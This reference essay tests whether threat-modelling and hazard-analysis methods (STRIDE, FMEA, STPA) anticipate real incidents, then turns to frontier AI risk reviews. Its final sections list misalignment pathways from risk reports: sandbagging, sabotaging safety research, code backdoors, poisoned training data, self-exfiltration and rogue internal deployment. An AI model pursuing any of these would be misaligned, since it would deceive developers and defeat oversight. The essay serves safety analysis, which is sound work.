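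Catalogues added prompt injection fairly quickly. OWASP put it first in its initial top ten for language model applications in August 2023, eleven months after Willison named it. In *LLM in the Middle*, Moia, Sanz and colleagues (2025) drew on 198 works about attacks on such systems and defences against them, and cited a classification of 29 techniques for attacking a model through its prompt. They also note that people often use "prompt injection" interchangeably with "jailbreak", which usually means getting a model to break its own rules. Because the boundary between the terms is so vague, two examiners could easily disagree about whether the next attack through a prompt belongs to a new class.

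### Return-oriented programming and dependency confusion

Around 2004, operating system makers began to mark memory as either writable or executable. Attackers could still overflow a buffer and write their own code into memory, but the processor would refuse to run it. The defence relied on attackers needing to bring their own code. People already knew that an attacker could instead call whole functions from the system's libraries, but many hoped that removing the dangerous functions would help. In *The Geometry of Innocent Flesh on the Bone* (2007), Shacham showed that it would not. His technique, return-oriented programming, strings together short fragments of code already in the program. Each fragment ends in a return instruction, and the attacker controls where each return leads. With enough fragments, the attacker can perform any computation. An analyst using STRIDE would have identified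 elevation of privilege at the vulnerable process, noted the new defence, and marked the threat as dealt with.

Dependency confusion exploits the way companies build software from both public packages and their own private ones. If an attacker publishes a package with the same name as a private one and a higher version number, some installation tools will fetch the attacker's package. Birsan, who reported this in *Dependency Confusion* (2021), used harmless packages to run code inside more than 35 organisations, including Apple and Microsoft. A 2020 entry in the public register of flaws had already described the mechanism in pip, the standard installer for Python, with a note that the behaviour was intentional and that users were responsible for using the relevant option safely. STRIDE would have helped if the diagram had included the computer that builds the software, which a diagram of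 the finished product leaves out. The public package store would then have appeared as an external entity across a trust boundary. STRIDE's chart lists spoofing as a threat to such entities, so an obvious question would have been whether a package was really the company's own.

### Known attacks that the analysis missed

Cash machines used strong encryption from early on, and banks told customers who complained of phantom withdrawals that the systems could not be at fault. Ross Anderson, who advised people in disputes with their banks, collected cases from Britain and elsewhere in *Why Cryptosystems Fail* (1993). He found that most of the frauds came from errors in how the banks had built and managed their systems, not from code-breaking.

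One clerk issued himself an extra card for a customer's account and made 43 withdrawals of £200. He could hide them from the customer because the bank left any item already printed on a cash-machine statement off the statement it posted to her. When she complained, the bank did not believe her. Other thieves stood in queues to watch people type their PINs, then picked up their discarded receipts. Some banks printed the full account number on the receipt, which was all a thief needed to make a working card. At another bank, the encrypted PIN on the card's magnetic strip was not linked to the account number, so a criminal could put somebody else's account number on his own card and use it with his own PIN.

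Anderson argues that the designers concentrated on what could happen instead of what was likely to. They prepared for criminals with the skills of a government eavesdropping agency, but the actual attackers were dishonest clerks and people who looked over shoulders, and none of their attacks was new. An attack tree with prices on the leaves would have shown the imbalance, because bribing a clerk or being one costs far less than breaking a cipher. But the same designers might have left the clerk out of the tree, since they took the bank's staff and procedures as given.

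The banks also kept frauds secret, which made the mistake harder to correct because a designer at one bank could not learn from another's losses. Anderson contrasts this with aviation, where investigators publish the causes of a crash and the whole industry learns from it. Criminals shared information more freely than the banks did, and instructions for the trick with the account number circulated in British prisons.

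Microsoft knew of the threat behind the animated cursor attack, had a procedure for finding it, and had already fixed almost the same flaw. Windows loads animated cursors from files, and each file has a header that records its own length. The code copied this header into a 36-byte buffer. Without a check on the recorded length, a longer header would overwrite the memory beyond the buffer and could give an attacker control of the computer. In January 2005 Microsoft added a check on the first header in the file, but a file can contain a second header, and the function that copied it had no check. In March 2007 attackers were using this flaw to take over the computers of people who visited a web page.

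Michael Howard, who had helped develop the STRIDE chart, reviewed the safeguards in *Lessons Learned from the Animated Cursor Security Bug* (2007), a candid post on Microsoft's blog.

| Safeguard | Why it missed the flaw |
|---|---|
| Fuzzing, in which testers feed a program damaged files | None of the sample cursor files had a second header |
| A ban on dangerous copying functions | The function used here was not on the banned list |
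| A guard value that reveals when data overflows | The compiler added it only to functions holding certain kinds of data, and this one held another kind |

Each of the three safeguards depended on a list someone had compiled, of sample files, banned functions or data types, and each list lacked the entry needed to catch this flaw. A STRIDE chart could hardly have done more against this kind of flaw. By 2007 Microsoft treated "a malicious file takes control of the program that opens it" as a standard threat, and it was testing cursor files for that reason. The analysts had identified the right threat and the right piece of code, but the remaining error was a single missing comparison, which no design diagram would show.

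### Coding the cases

The table grades each attack twice because the result depends heavily on how one defines a mechanism. Under the narrow definition, SQL injection means getting a database to treat data as commands. Under the broad one, it means getting any program to do so, which people had already done with operating systems. Seven of the ten cases are new classes under the narrow definition, but only covert channels are new under the broad one. An analyst could in principle have found most of the others by borrowing a mechanism from a neighbouring field, but with STRIDE and attack trees the analyst has to work out which field to borrow from.

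"Assumed away" means that a specification, a defence or a settled belief of the time excluded the attack. "Not listed" means that the relevant documents did not mention it. Some cases could fit either label. For example, designers before 1996 arguably assumed away the timing attack, since they thought accidental leaks were small, but Kocher reports this as an intuition, not as a premise of any design. The table omits the cache channel that Sibert and colleagues described in 1995, because analysts found it and the manufacturers left it open.

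The coding is this reference's own, and the cases are not a random sample. Most are well known because they surprised people, whereas an attack that a good threat model prevented leaves no case to study. The table therefore shows the kinds of failure but not how often each occurs. Only one case is a flaw missed in the code, and that proportion is especially misleading because many of the zero-days that Google reviewed were familiar flaws in finished products.

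| Case | Grade, narrow definition | Grade, broad definition | Type of miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert channels (1973) | New class | New class | Not listed |
| Cash-machine fraud (1993) | New instance | New instance | Assumed away |
| Timing attack on keys (1996) | New class | Transferred class, from covert channels | Not listed |
| SQL injection (1998) | New class | Transferred class, from operating-system commands | Not listed |
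| Return-oriented programming (2007) | New class | New instance of reusing a program's own code | Assumed away |
| Animated cursor flaw (2007) | New instance | New instance | Listed but missed in the code |
| Rowhammer (2014) | New class | Transferred class, from attacks that cause hardware faults | Assumed away |
| Spectre and Meltdown (2018) | New class | New instance of leaks through the cache | Assumed away |
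| Dependency confusion (2021) | Transferred class, from a report on one installer | New instance of passing off a false package as a real one | Assumed away |
| Prompt injection (2022) | New class | Transferred class, from SQL injection | Not listed |

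## Safety engineering: hazard analyses compared with later incidents

Security researchers can rarely compare a victim's threat model with the attacks that followed. Safety engineers study hazards, which are much like threats except that nobody has to intend the harm. They can more easily compare their analyses with later incidents, because a hospital that analyses how a treatment could go wrong also logs the times it did. *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (2023) describes comparing a hazard analysis with recorded incidents as one way to assess whether a method finds all the causes of a hazard, which is otherwise hard to tell.

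The results only partly carry over to security, because attackers, unlike accidents, adapt to defenses. Suppose a hospital lists the failures behind 59% of its incidents and prevents all of them. The other failures continue at about their old rate, so incidents fall by about 59%. But an attacker who finds 59% of the routes closed can take one of the others, so the number of successful attacks may not fall at all.

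### Parts, guide words and control actions

In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), a team goes through a machine part by part, or a procedure step by step, and lists the ways each part or step can fail. The team scores each failure for severity, probability and difficulty of detection, usually from 1 to 10, then multiplies the three scores to decide what to fix first. FMEA is the usual choice in medicine. Of the 62 studies in the *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy*, 48 used a standard form of it.

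In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a method from the chemical industry, a team considers what each flow in a plant is supposed to do and applies guide words such as "no", "more", "less" and "reverse". For a coolant pipe, "less" prompts the team to ask what could reduce the flow, and "reverse" what could send the coolant backwards.

Nancy Leveson of MIT developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) in the early 2000s as a way to look for failures of control instead of broken parts. The case of a hospital patient who needs an antibiotic by drip illustrates its four stages.

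1. The analysts name the losses they want to prevent, such as harm to the patient, and the hazards that could lead to them. In STPA, a hazard is a state of the whole system that will cause a loss under the worst conditions. Here it is too much or too little of the drug in the patient's blood.
2. They draw the control structure, a diagram of who controls what and what feedback each controller gets. The doctor prescribes the drug, the nurse gives it, and the laboratory reports its level in the blood to the doctor.
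3. They take each control action and ask when it would be unsafe.
4. They work out how each unsafe action could come about. These explanations are called loss scenarios.

The third stage uses four prompts, shown here for the action "the nurse gives a dose".

| The action is | Unsafe control action |
|---|---|
| Missing | The nurse does not give a dose that the patient needs |
| Wrongly given | The nurse gives a dose when the level in the blood is already too high |
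| Mistimed | The nurse gives the next dose before the laboratory has reported the level |
| Of the wrong duration | The nurse stops the drip before the whole dose has gone in |

For the fourth stage, *STPA for Software Systems*, a set of slides from Google (Klein, Holthaus and Barroso, 2025), suggests four places to look. The controller may decide badly despite good feedback, the feedback may be wrong, late or missing, the action may never arrive, or it may arrive and have no effect. If a patient misses a dose, for example, the nurse may have thought a colleague was responsible for it, or the chart may have wrongly shown it as given. The nurse may also have started the drip when the tube was blocked or the needle had slipped out of the vein.

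*The Evolution of SRE at Google*, Google's article about the engineers who keep its services running, claims that only four types of unsafe control action are possible. That may well be true, but it is a claim about categories, like the claim that every attack fits one of STRIDE's six. Someone still has to think of the specific failure, such as the slipped needle.

### Antibiotics in two hospitals

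In 2009, two teams from two hospitals in the same English trust used FMEA to analyse how staff prescribe, give and monitor the antibiotics vancomycin and gentamicin. Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, compared the teams' lists with the trust's incident database. They found 52 incidents involving the two drugs and excluded 30, including any that concerned children, patients on dialysis or a type of infusion the teams had agreed to leave out.

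| Type of incident | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Listed by the FMEA teams | 13 | 59% |
| Omitted dose, not listed | 7 | 32% |
| Wrong route prescribed, not listed | 2 | 9% |
| Total | 22 | 100% |

With only 22 incidents, the 59% is a rough figure, with a 95% confidence interval of about 39% to 77%. Even that interval assumes the incidents are unrelated, although seven of them were the same mistake. All nine misses came from two gaps in the lists. Adding one line, "the patient does not receive the dose", would have raised the coverage to 20 of 22, or 91%.

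STPA's first prompt and HAZOP's guide word "no" both lead directly to a line for omitted doses. That is easy to see after reading which incidents the teams missed, and it isn't evidence that a team using either method in 2009 would have written the line down. The teams used FMEA, which already involves considering how each step can fail. The simplest failure is that nobody does the step, yet the teams left out omitted doses.

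The incidents date from January 2006 to January 2009, before the teams met, so the comparison tests whether staff would list the kinds of mistake that colleagues in their own hospitals had already reported, not whether they could predict new ones. The staff missed the most common kind, even though listing mistakes that have already happened should be easier than foreseeing new ones.

Incident logs are also incomplete. The teams expected most of the failures they listed to happen at least once a month, whereas staff who had reported similar incidents mostly expected them to recur about once a year. The teams may have overestimated how often failures happen, or staff may have reported only a fraction of them. Shebl and colleagues also sent the lists to 56 health workers, but got only three replies, which did little to resolve the question. In one, a consultant noted that the teams had left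 out checking for allergies and recording the patient's weight and age.

Multiplying the scores is also a problem because they are ranks, not measurements. Raising severity from 3 to 4 adds 64 points if the other two scores are both 8, but raising it from 8 to 9 adds only 24 if the other scores are 3 and 8. A hazard can therefore be on the list and still get little attention.

### Two workshops at a blood-clotting clinic

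Potts, Anderson and colleagues (2014), in *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods*, compared two methods with each other and with what a service already knew about its risks. The service monitors patients in London who take warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. Two groups of five, each with the same mix of pharmacists, an administrator and a software developer, worked through the same diagram of the service's tasks. One group used a version of FMEA for health care (HFMEA), and the other used the Structured What-If Technique (SWIFT), a form of brainstorming with guide words and prompts. At the step "obtain patient list", for example, the facilitators asked the SWIFT group what would happen if nobody obtained the list.

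| | SWIFT | HFMEA |
|---|---|---|
| Length of workshop | 2 hours | 6 hours, with lunch |
| Risks listed | 61 | 72 |
| Fully matched on the other list | 17 | 16 |
| Partly matched | 11 | 14 |
| Not matched | 33 | 42 |
| Overlap, with partial matches counted as half | 37% | 32% |

The HFMEA group gave 12 risks the highest rating and marked them for further analysis. None of these had a full match on the SWIFT list, and seven had no match at all. Potts and colleagues used capture-recapture to estimate a total of 190 risks from the overlap between the lists. The two lists together contain about 110 different risks, so about 80 would be on neither. Only one group used each method, so the difference between the lists may be due as much to the people and the hours they spent as to the methods.

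Potts and colleagues then compared both lists with earlier incident investigations, staff interviews and the minutes of the board that oversees the service. They give no percentage, but report that the lists agreed with these sources even less than the two workshops agreed with each other.

| What the earlier work had raised | In the workshops |
|---|---|
| Communication with family doctors and other services | Largely absent |
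| Whether patients understand their treatment | HFMEA group set the general issue aside because it did not fit the procedure; SWIFT group did not record it |
| Choice and checking of the blood-testing machines | Largely absent |
| Suitability of the rooms | Largely absent |
| Hygiene and needle safety | Never mentioned |

Much of this is due to the task diagram, which showed only the steps that the service controlled. Earlier investigations and interviews strongly indicated that the most serious risks arose when patients moved between services. Those risks were the safety equivalent of an out-of-model attack. Questions about steps would also have missed a machine that gives false readings or a room that is too small, because neither is a step in a procedure. Capture-recapture could not reveal what both groups missed because they had the same diagram.

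Nine of the ten participants still thought their workshop had identified the most serious hazards. Similarly, the people who judged an incomplete fault tree barely noticed the missing branches.

This study did not compare its list of hazards with later incidents either. Threat models still need to be tested by comparing dated lists with later events. That test would be simpler in a hospital than in a company worried about attackers, because nobody would be trying to exploit the hospital's list.

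### STPA against FMEA in the classroom

*A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015) compared STPA, FMEA and fault trees with 21 students in three groups of seven. The students analysed the software for a train's doors, a car's anti-lock brakes and a system that warns pilots of a collision. Each group used every method once, on a different system each time, with two hours of training and two hours of work per method. The students wrote safety requirements, each stating that a hazard must not occur. For example, the hazard "the doors open while the train is moving" becomes the requirement "the doors must not open while the train is moving".

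| Average per method | Fault tree | FMEA | STPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Recall" | 0.23 | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| Share of requirement types covered | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Minutes needed | 88 | 94 | 116 |

STPA did best on both counts but took the longest. It produced about 10% more per minute than FMEA. The difference in effectiveness was statistically significant, although it is based on nine group reports.

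Abdulkhaleq and Wagner used "recall" in a different sense from the threat-modeling experiments. They divided the number of requirements from one method by the number from all three, so a hazard that no student thought of could not lower any score. The three figures add up to 1, which suggests that the researchers combined the three lists without removing duplicates. If so, each figure is a method's share of all the requirements the students wrote, and three groups with identical, perfect lists would each have scored 0.33.

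The second row has a different weakness. The researchers took their types of requirement partly from a NASA book on software safety and partly from a classification in Leveson's own book on control flaws. Students who had just learned her method would naturally write requirements that fit her categories.

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner also describe a case study in which Leveson and colleagues applied STPA to an aircraft's wheel brakes and compared the results with those of the aviation industry's recommended process. STPA identified hazards that the standard process had omitted, especially those involving software, human factors and operations. The result is believable because STPA was designed for these areas. But Leveson invented the method she was evaluating, and neither study checked the hazard lists against real accidents.

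### Google's pilot and the hindsight in it

Google's use of STPA, which began in 2020, comes closer to a comparison with real incidents. In 2021, Falzone and Thomas published an account of a pilot on the reliability of Google's services. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025), which proposes the method for advanced AI systems, reports that two engineers worked part-time for five months. If they had done the analysis at the start, fixing the defects they identified "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents".

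This would be a good result for a few months of work if true, but the claim is retrospective. Someone who has read an outage report knows which part of the system to examine closely. Once everybody knows the cause, an entry such as "the controller receives wrong feedback" will also seem to describe the outage precisely. Mylius does not say whether the two engineers knew about the four incidents when they did the analysis, or who decided that the defects matched.

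The claim also omits the total number of major incidents. If the services in the pilot had five over the period, the analysis covered 80% of them, but if they had fifty, it covered 8%. To prevent an outage, engineers would also have had to pick the right defect from the list and fix it in time. Knowing how many defects were on the list, and what share of them were real, would help in judging how likely that was.

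A 2021 outage illustrates the difficulty. Google's quota rightsizer is a program that monitors how much computing capacity each internal service uses and reduces the allowance of any service that consistently uses less than it is allowed. The obvious unsafe control action is reducing an allowance below what the service needs. When engineers asked how this could happen, one scenario "quickly jumped out" at them. Calculating current use was complicated, and if the result was too low, the rightsizer would work as designed and leave the service without enough capacity.

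In 2021 the scenario from the analysis happened to a critical service. The rightsizer held the reduction for several weeks so that somebody could intervene, but no one received a warning, and the reduction caused a significant outage. Google's article describes the analysis before the outage but does not state which happened first. If the engineers already knew about the outage, it is not surprising that they noticed the scenario easily.

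Klein and colleagues offer a better case, because the incident had not happened. Google Maps receives lists of closed roads from outside suppliers. A program compared each new list with the previous one and sent only the differences to the map. Suppose a new list adds 25th Street and the program sends the closure, but it never reaches the map. The next list still includes 25th Street, so the program finds no difference and doesn't resend the closure. The map continues to show the road as open.

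Every component in this scenario works as designed. The analysts started from the unsafe control action "the program does not create a closure when a closed road is missing from the map" and examined how the program tracked the map's contents. It used the last list as a record of those contents and received no feedback from the map itself. The analysis took 26 hours of engineers' time and needed little more than the design documents.

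Hindsight cannot explain this finding. The design flaw was real, and readers can follow the steps that led to its discovery. Klein and colleagues also claim that an incident "never happened" because of the analysis, but nobody can check that claim, for the reasons Herley gives.

### Recall or discovery

Potts and colleagues asked participants whether the workshop had identified hazards they hadn't known about. According to the paper's text, only HFMEA participants thought so, but its table of replies lists a yes from four of the five HFMEA participants and all five SWIFT participants. Even ten clear answers would not show that a method had discovered anything, because a hazard that is new to the administrator may be one the pharmacist has known about for years.

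Guide words prompt the team to look for hazards, but the team has to identify them from its own knowledge. "Less" prompts the team to consider a reduced flow, and an engineer who remembers that this kind of valve sticks supplies the cause. Klein and colleagues openly rely on such knowledge, and their instructions for the fourth stage are to ask the system's experts a series of questions. One question is why an engineer might fail to undo a faulty software update even though errors are visible. One possible answer is that two teams share the duty and each expects the other to respond. People who have worked such shifts will think of this answer, but an outsider might not.

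Control structures can do a little more, because a diagram can show that something is missing. Holthaus's *Teaching a new way to prevent outages at Google* describes a real analysis that used a control structure with only four boxes. The analysts immediately noticed that one controller lacked the feedback it needed for its decisions, without having to remember an earlier outage. Kemmerer's matrix helps in a similar way when two marks in the same row reveal a possible channel. Holthaus finds that software teams usually design the control path with care and spend less time, if any, on the feedback, so it makes sense that the method finds the most problems there.

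These findings are new instances of known kinds of flaw. Engineers have long known that a program can lose track of the thing it controls if it never checks that thing's state, but nobody had noticed this problem in Google Maps. The flaw fits Holthaus's definition of "unknown unknowns" as risks that people are unaware of and not actively looking for. The replay attack at Fabrikam would also fit this definition.

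In *STPA for Software Workshop*, an announcement for a training session, Klein offers the prospect of "a comprehensive list of possible outage scenarios". The evidence does not show that such a list would be comprehensive, because Google reports that its analyses have found hundreds of scenarios but not how many later outages came from scenarios the analyses had missed.

STPA also depends heavily on who uses it. Holthaus says that choosing the right level of detail for the diagram was a major challenge to teach in two days, and that most people who attended a later three-day workshop did not go on to try STPA on their own systems. The analyst must know the system well enough to draw the arrows, because the rest of the analysis is based on them. An engineer drawing a control structure for a computer's memory before Rowhammer was discovered would have had no reason to include an arrow from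 reading a row to changing its neighbour.

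## Alignment reviews: how hazard lists are made and whether a method can extend them

Companies that build advanced AI models keep lists of what could go wrong, and alignment reviewers check new models against them. Most of these companies also publish a safety framework, which explains what abilities would make a model dangerous and what the company will do if a model has them. Mylius looked at how developers' frameworks described the search for hazards as of 2025. The frameworks mentioned workshops, exercises with experts, internal discussions and forecasting, but no systematic method. A company may have a method that it doesn't describe, so Mylius recommends that developers publish whatever methods they use.

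### Who decides what goes into a framework

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) lists four dangers that the company must always assess. Models could help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons. They could also help well-funded teams develop new ones. Models with access to sensitive systems could commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe more likely. Finally, models could automate research so thoroughly that they upset the balance of power between countries.

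Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report that covers at least these four dangers and explains the criteria for choosing them. Company specialists write the draft, and colleagues check it for weak methods and gaps in the analysis. Anthropic usually asks trusted outsiders for comments, and then the chief executive and a designated officer approve the report. They also propose changes to the policy, which the board must approve. The policy specifies in detail who approves an entry but gives no method for coming up with new ones.

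Anthropic (2026) keeps a public record of these changes. In March 2025 it added a threshold for models that could help moderately resourced governments develop weapons of mass destruction, and split its threshold for automated research in two. In April 2026 it reworded the research threshold because readers had found it ambiguous. In May it revised the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. All of these changes refine thresholds for dangers that were already on the list.

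Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company tracks a danger if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could already do, and either sudden or impossible to remedy. Ideas come from OpenAI's own research and outside experts, and an internal Safety Advisory Group advises the leadership. Three categories met the criteria: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. Sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability, went on a second list of topics for research. The measurability criterion works against unfamiliar dangers, because tests don't yet exist for dangers that nobody has studied. The criterion is still reasonable because the company has to decide whether a model has crossed a line.

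Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* starts from severe harms. Researchers work out how a model could contribute to each harm and the minimum ability it would need. As in an attack tree with the harm at its root, the researchers have to think of the branches themselves. In September 2025 the company added a capability level for harmful manipulation.

### Anthropic's eight pathways

Anthropic also lists specific ways a model could cause a catastrophe. Its *2025 Pilot Risk Report* analysed the "most salient pathways" to sabotage by the model Claude Opus 4. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a post on the forum LessWrong, lists the eight pathways in the company's August 2026 Risk Report.

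| Pathway | What the model would do |
|---|---|
| Diffuse sandbagging | Put less than full effort into safety research across many tasks |
| Targeted undermining | Sabotage particular pieces of safety research |
| Code backdoors | Hide weaknesses in code for a later misaligned model to use |
| Poisoned training data | Plant data that makes later models misaligned |
| Self-exfiltration | Copy itself to outside computers and run there |
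| Rogue internal deployment | Keep running undetected on the company's own computers |
| Other AI developers | Undermine their research |
| Major governments | Undermine their decisions |

SOFX's *Anthropic Safety Report Finds AI Model Assisted Chemical Weapon Development in Testing* names the same eight. It covers an earlier report, apparently Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* of February 2026 on Claude Opus 4.6. If so, the list stayed the same for six months. The threat model's heading changed from "Sabotage" in Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) to "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" by August.

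The reports may agree because their authors found the important pathways early or because each report started from the previous one's list, and we can't tell which from their agreement alone.

The LessWrong post sorts the pathways into four pairs: interfering with safety research, helping later models, evading control, and causing harm in outside organisations. Reviewers could use these pairs as prompts. For example, the pair on helping later models covers code and data, so reviewers could ask what else passes from one generation of models to the next, such as the instructions for the people who grade a model's answers or the tests that determine which version the company keeps. Both could fit under an existing pathway, but they are more specific than the existing entries and so easier to guard against. The post does not describe any such procedure at Anthropic.

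### The risk outside the list

Anthropic's August report does allow for harm that takes some other route. As the post explains, the report starts from the total catastrophic harm to expect from misaligned models after defences have done their work. Call this R. It has three parts:

R = C + U + E

C is harm through the eight pathways, and U is harm through any other pathway. Both cover unintended misalignment. E is harm from misalignment that a person or an AI engineered on purpose.

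Anthropic further divides C into known misalignment, unknown misalignment that shows up across many kinds of input, and unknown misalignment that appears only in particular contexts. For each, the expected harm is the probability that the misalignment occurs, times the harm it would do, times the fraction of that harm that defences fail to stop.

Most of the argument concerns C. For U, Anthropic claims that its threat modeling is sufficient and the remaining risk is low. The post's author finds this unsatisfying and summarises the argument as "we tried our best to think of risk pathways". That is weak support for a low estimate. When students and car mechanics judged an incomplete fault tree, they gave far too little weight to the causes it left out.

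U also matters more as the defences improve. Suppose, with invented numbers, that C is 90 and U is 10. If new defences cut C to 9 and leave U unchanged, the unlisted pathways' share of the total rises from 10% to 10/19, or 53%.

In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), a review on his blog, Zvi Mowshowitz rejects the claim that the threat modeling is sufficient. He considers the eight pathways a decent list of things that might go wrong, but argues that handling them is little evidence about unexpected dangers unless they were a "held out test set". In machine learning, this means examples kept out of a model's training and used to test it, since a model may score well on its training examples only because it has memorised them. The eight pathways were not held out in this sense, because Anthropic's reviewers knew them when they argued that the company could handle them.

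A company could create a held-out set by asking a separate team to write pathways without seeing the existing list or the defences. It could then check whether the defences would stop those pathways. If the defences stopped all of 20 randomly chosen pathways, the company could be 95% confident that they would fail against at most about 14% of the pathways such a team would write (1 − 0.05^(1/20)). This figure would not cover pathways that no such team would think of.

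Anthropic's claim that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities supports a low U better than the length of its list does. Such capabilities would let a model plan or act against its developers without leaving evidence. If the claim is true, developers have some protection against every pathway that requires concealment, listed or not. KAISER similarly blocked Meltdown, although its designers had built it for another purpose. But according to Mowshowitz, Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if this one were false.

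Cybersecurity shows that important risks can fall outside a hazard list. Offensive hacking is not one of the four dangers in Anthropic's policy, yet ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) identifies it as the largest cause of change in the August report. Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophe from misalignment from "very low" to "low" because of incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. Hacking was already a known danger. Mowshowitz understands the case for leaving it out, that it may not be catastrophic enough by itself, but he thinks a developer has to deal with it in practice.

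Outside reviewers could notice missing entries, although their task is to assess the claims a report makes. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's February chapter on automated research. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR grades each major claim on whether Anthropic supplied enough information, whether its reasoning was rigorous, and whether METR agreed. These grades are closer to precision than to recall, since they apply to claims that Anthropic chose to make, but a reviewer may still point out an omission when explaining a disagreement. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the research institute GovAI welcomes the Risk Reports but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting.

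### Test scenarios and catalogues

Reviewers also test models directly, and software now does part of this work. A researcher gives Petri, a free tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, a short instruction in ordinary language, such as to find out whether a model would hide a billing error from a clinic's patients if the manager asked it to. One AI model, the auditor, plays the manager, invents the clinic's records and talks to the model under test. If a line of questioning is unproductive, the auditor can go back and try another. A second model reads the conversation and scores it on a list of qualities, such as deception.

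The first release came with 111 such instructions, and because the tool is public, anyone can write more. The auditor can produce situations that the researcher never imagined, so Petri is good at finding new instances of a suspected fault. A person still has to suspect the fault and list the qualities to score. A researcher who reads the conversations might notice other faults, but that depends on the reader.

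Reviewers who run out of ideas can consult catalogues of AI risks. The largest well-known one is the MIT AI Risk Repository. In 2024 it listed 777 risks from 43 earlier classifications, grouped into seven domains such as misinformation and privacy. It also classified each risk by whether a human or an AI causes it, whether the cause is intentional, and whether the risk arises before or after deployment.

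A collection like this helps reviewers remember known risks, and it can introduce them to a class of risk transferred from a field they don't follow. It can't supply a risk missing from all 43 classifications. Its size is also a poor guide to its coverage, because many of the classifications describe the same risks in different words.

The three ways of sorting may help more than the entries do, because they form a grid of eight cells (2 × 2 × 2) that reviewers can fill in. A reviewer who compared Anthropic's eight pathways with this grid would soon ask about unintended harm. Mowshowitz criticises the August report because its threat model concentrates on deliberate harm and excludes honest mistakes and sloppy code. Anthropic would have learned nothing new from the grid, however, because it had already considered honest mistakes and excluded them, much as the students and experts who used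 STRIDE excluded threats by assumption.

*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, a 2022 paper by Dan Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika, includes a questionnaire for researchers about how their own work might reduce or increase the risk of catastrophe. It also describes eight speculative hazards, including deception, power-seeking and abilities that emerge without warning. Unlike a database, the questionnaire makes researchers consider a particular project. As with any guide word, the answers have to come from what they know.

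### Whether to list attacks or reduce assumptions

Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks developers are wrong to rely on such lists. His 2017 essay *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* describes people who imagine attacks and block each one as having only "ordinary paranoia". People with a security mindset try to make safety depend on a few explicit assumptions.

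The clinic's stored passwords illustrate the difference. An ordinarily paranoid engineer lists the ways a thief might get the password file and blocks each one. Another engineer stores only scrambled versions of the passwords. This protects strong passwords even if a thief gets the file in a way neither engineer imagined, but only if the scrambling is hard to reverse. That is no longer a safe assumption for old algorithms such as MD5.

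Yudkowsky wrote the essay as a dialogue. Its argument, applied to AI, can be reconstructed as follows.

1. A capable adversary will use any route that works, whether or not it is on a list.
2. Reviewers can list only the routes they think of.
3. If a system is safe only because its developers blocked the listed routes, one missing route can make it unsafe.
4. Developers can't know that no route is missing.
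5. An argument from a few assumptions also covers routes nobody thought of, provided the assumptions are true.
6. So developers should try to need fewer assumptions before they try to write longer lists.

Other researchers want AI companies to adopt hazard methods from older industries. Leonie Koessler and Jonas Schuett reviewed ten risk assessment techniques for this purpose in 2023, including STPA. Shalaleh Rismani and colleagues tried STPA on several machine-learning systems in 2024 and found that it needed only modest changes. Mylius applied it to a more advanced system and found human, organisational and technical causes of harm that unstructured analysis might miss.

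These researchers can reply that reviewers with a good method don't have to rely on whatever comes to mind, since STPA requires them to examine every control action. Yudkowsky's side can answer that reviewers who are told where to look may still not think of the hazard. The hospital teams using FMEA had to consider how each step could fail, and they still left out the missed dose.

The claim that one missing route is enough is strongest against a determined adversary. Many AI failures are accidents, and preventing half of the likely ones is worthwhile. Mylius also cites Ryan Greenblatt's view that AI companies are unlikely to produce safety arguments that give high assurance. If companies deploy models anyway, a better hazard list will at least help them estimate the risk more accurately. Koessler and Schuett concede that the techniques they reviewed will not be sufficient for catastrophic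 risks, but they think companies should still use them.

A supporter of Yudkowsky might worry that a long list will make a company too confident. The blood-clotting workshops provide some evidence for this, since nearly everyone there trusted lists that left out whole areas.

Hazard analysts have a stronger reply, which is that an argument with few assumptions is still only as good as those assumptions, and people often don't notice what they are assuming. The banks that trusted their encryption also assumed, without examining it, that they could rely on their own clerks. A diagram of who controls what, and who reports to whom, can reveal that a safety argument depends on an employee whose work nobody checks. Yudkowsky could accept this use of hazard analysis, because it tests a safety argument rather than treating the hazard list as the argument.

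Yudkowsky and the hazard analysts still disagree about what to do when no short argument for a system's safety is available. Yudkowsky concludes that such a system is not safe and that nobody should pretend otherwise. The hazard analysts want to reduce the danger of the systems companies are building now. Yudkowsky is right about what a list can prove, as the theory of threat modeling confirms, but it doesn't follow that developers should list fewer hazards.

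Anthropic has combined the two approaches since its pilot report. In that report, it first argued that Claude Opus 4 probably had no consistent dangerous goals and could not reliably carry out complex sabotage unnoticed. These are general assumptions of the kind Yudkowsky prefers. Anthropic did not find them sufficient, so it also went through the most salient pathways one by one.

### How AI models differ from software

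Both approaches are harder to apply to AI models than to ordinary software. A STRIDE analyst can draw a program's processes and data flows because engineers designed them. A neural network consists of billions of numbers adjusted during training, and researchers don't agree on how to describe what happens inside it, so analysts have no standard diagram on which to mark where deception might begin.

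Anthropic defines misalignment, as Mowshowitz quotes it, as a property of a specific computation that a model performs, whether or not anyone can observe it. Like the attack tree whose only leaf is "reach the safe unseen", this definition leaves out very little. But reviewers can't list all of a model's computations, and Mowshowitz doesn't know how anyone would add up the harm from each.

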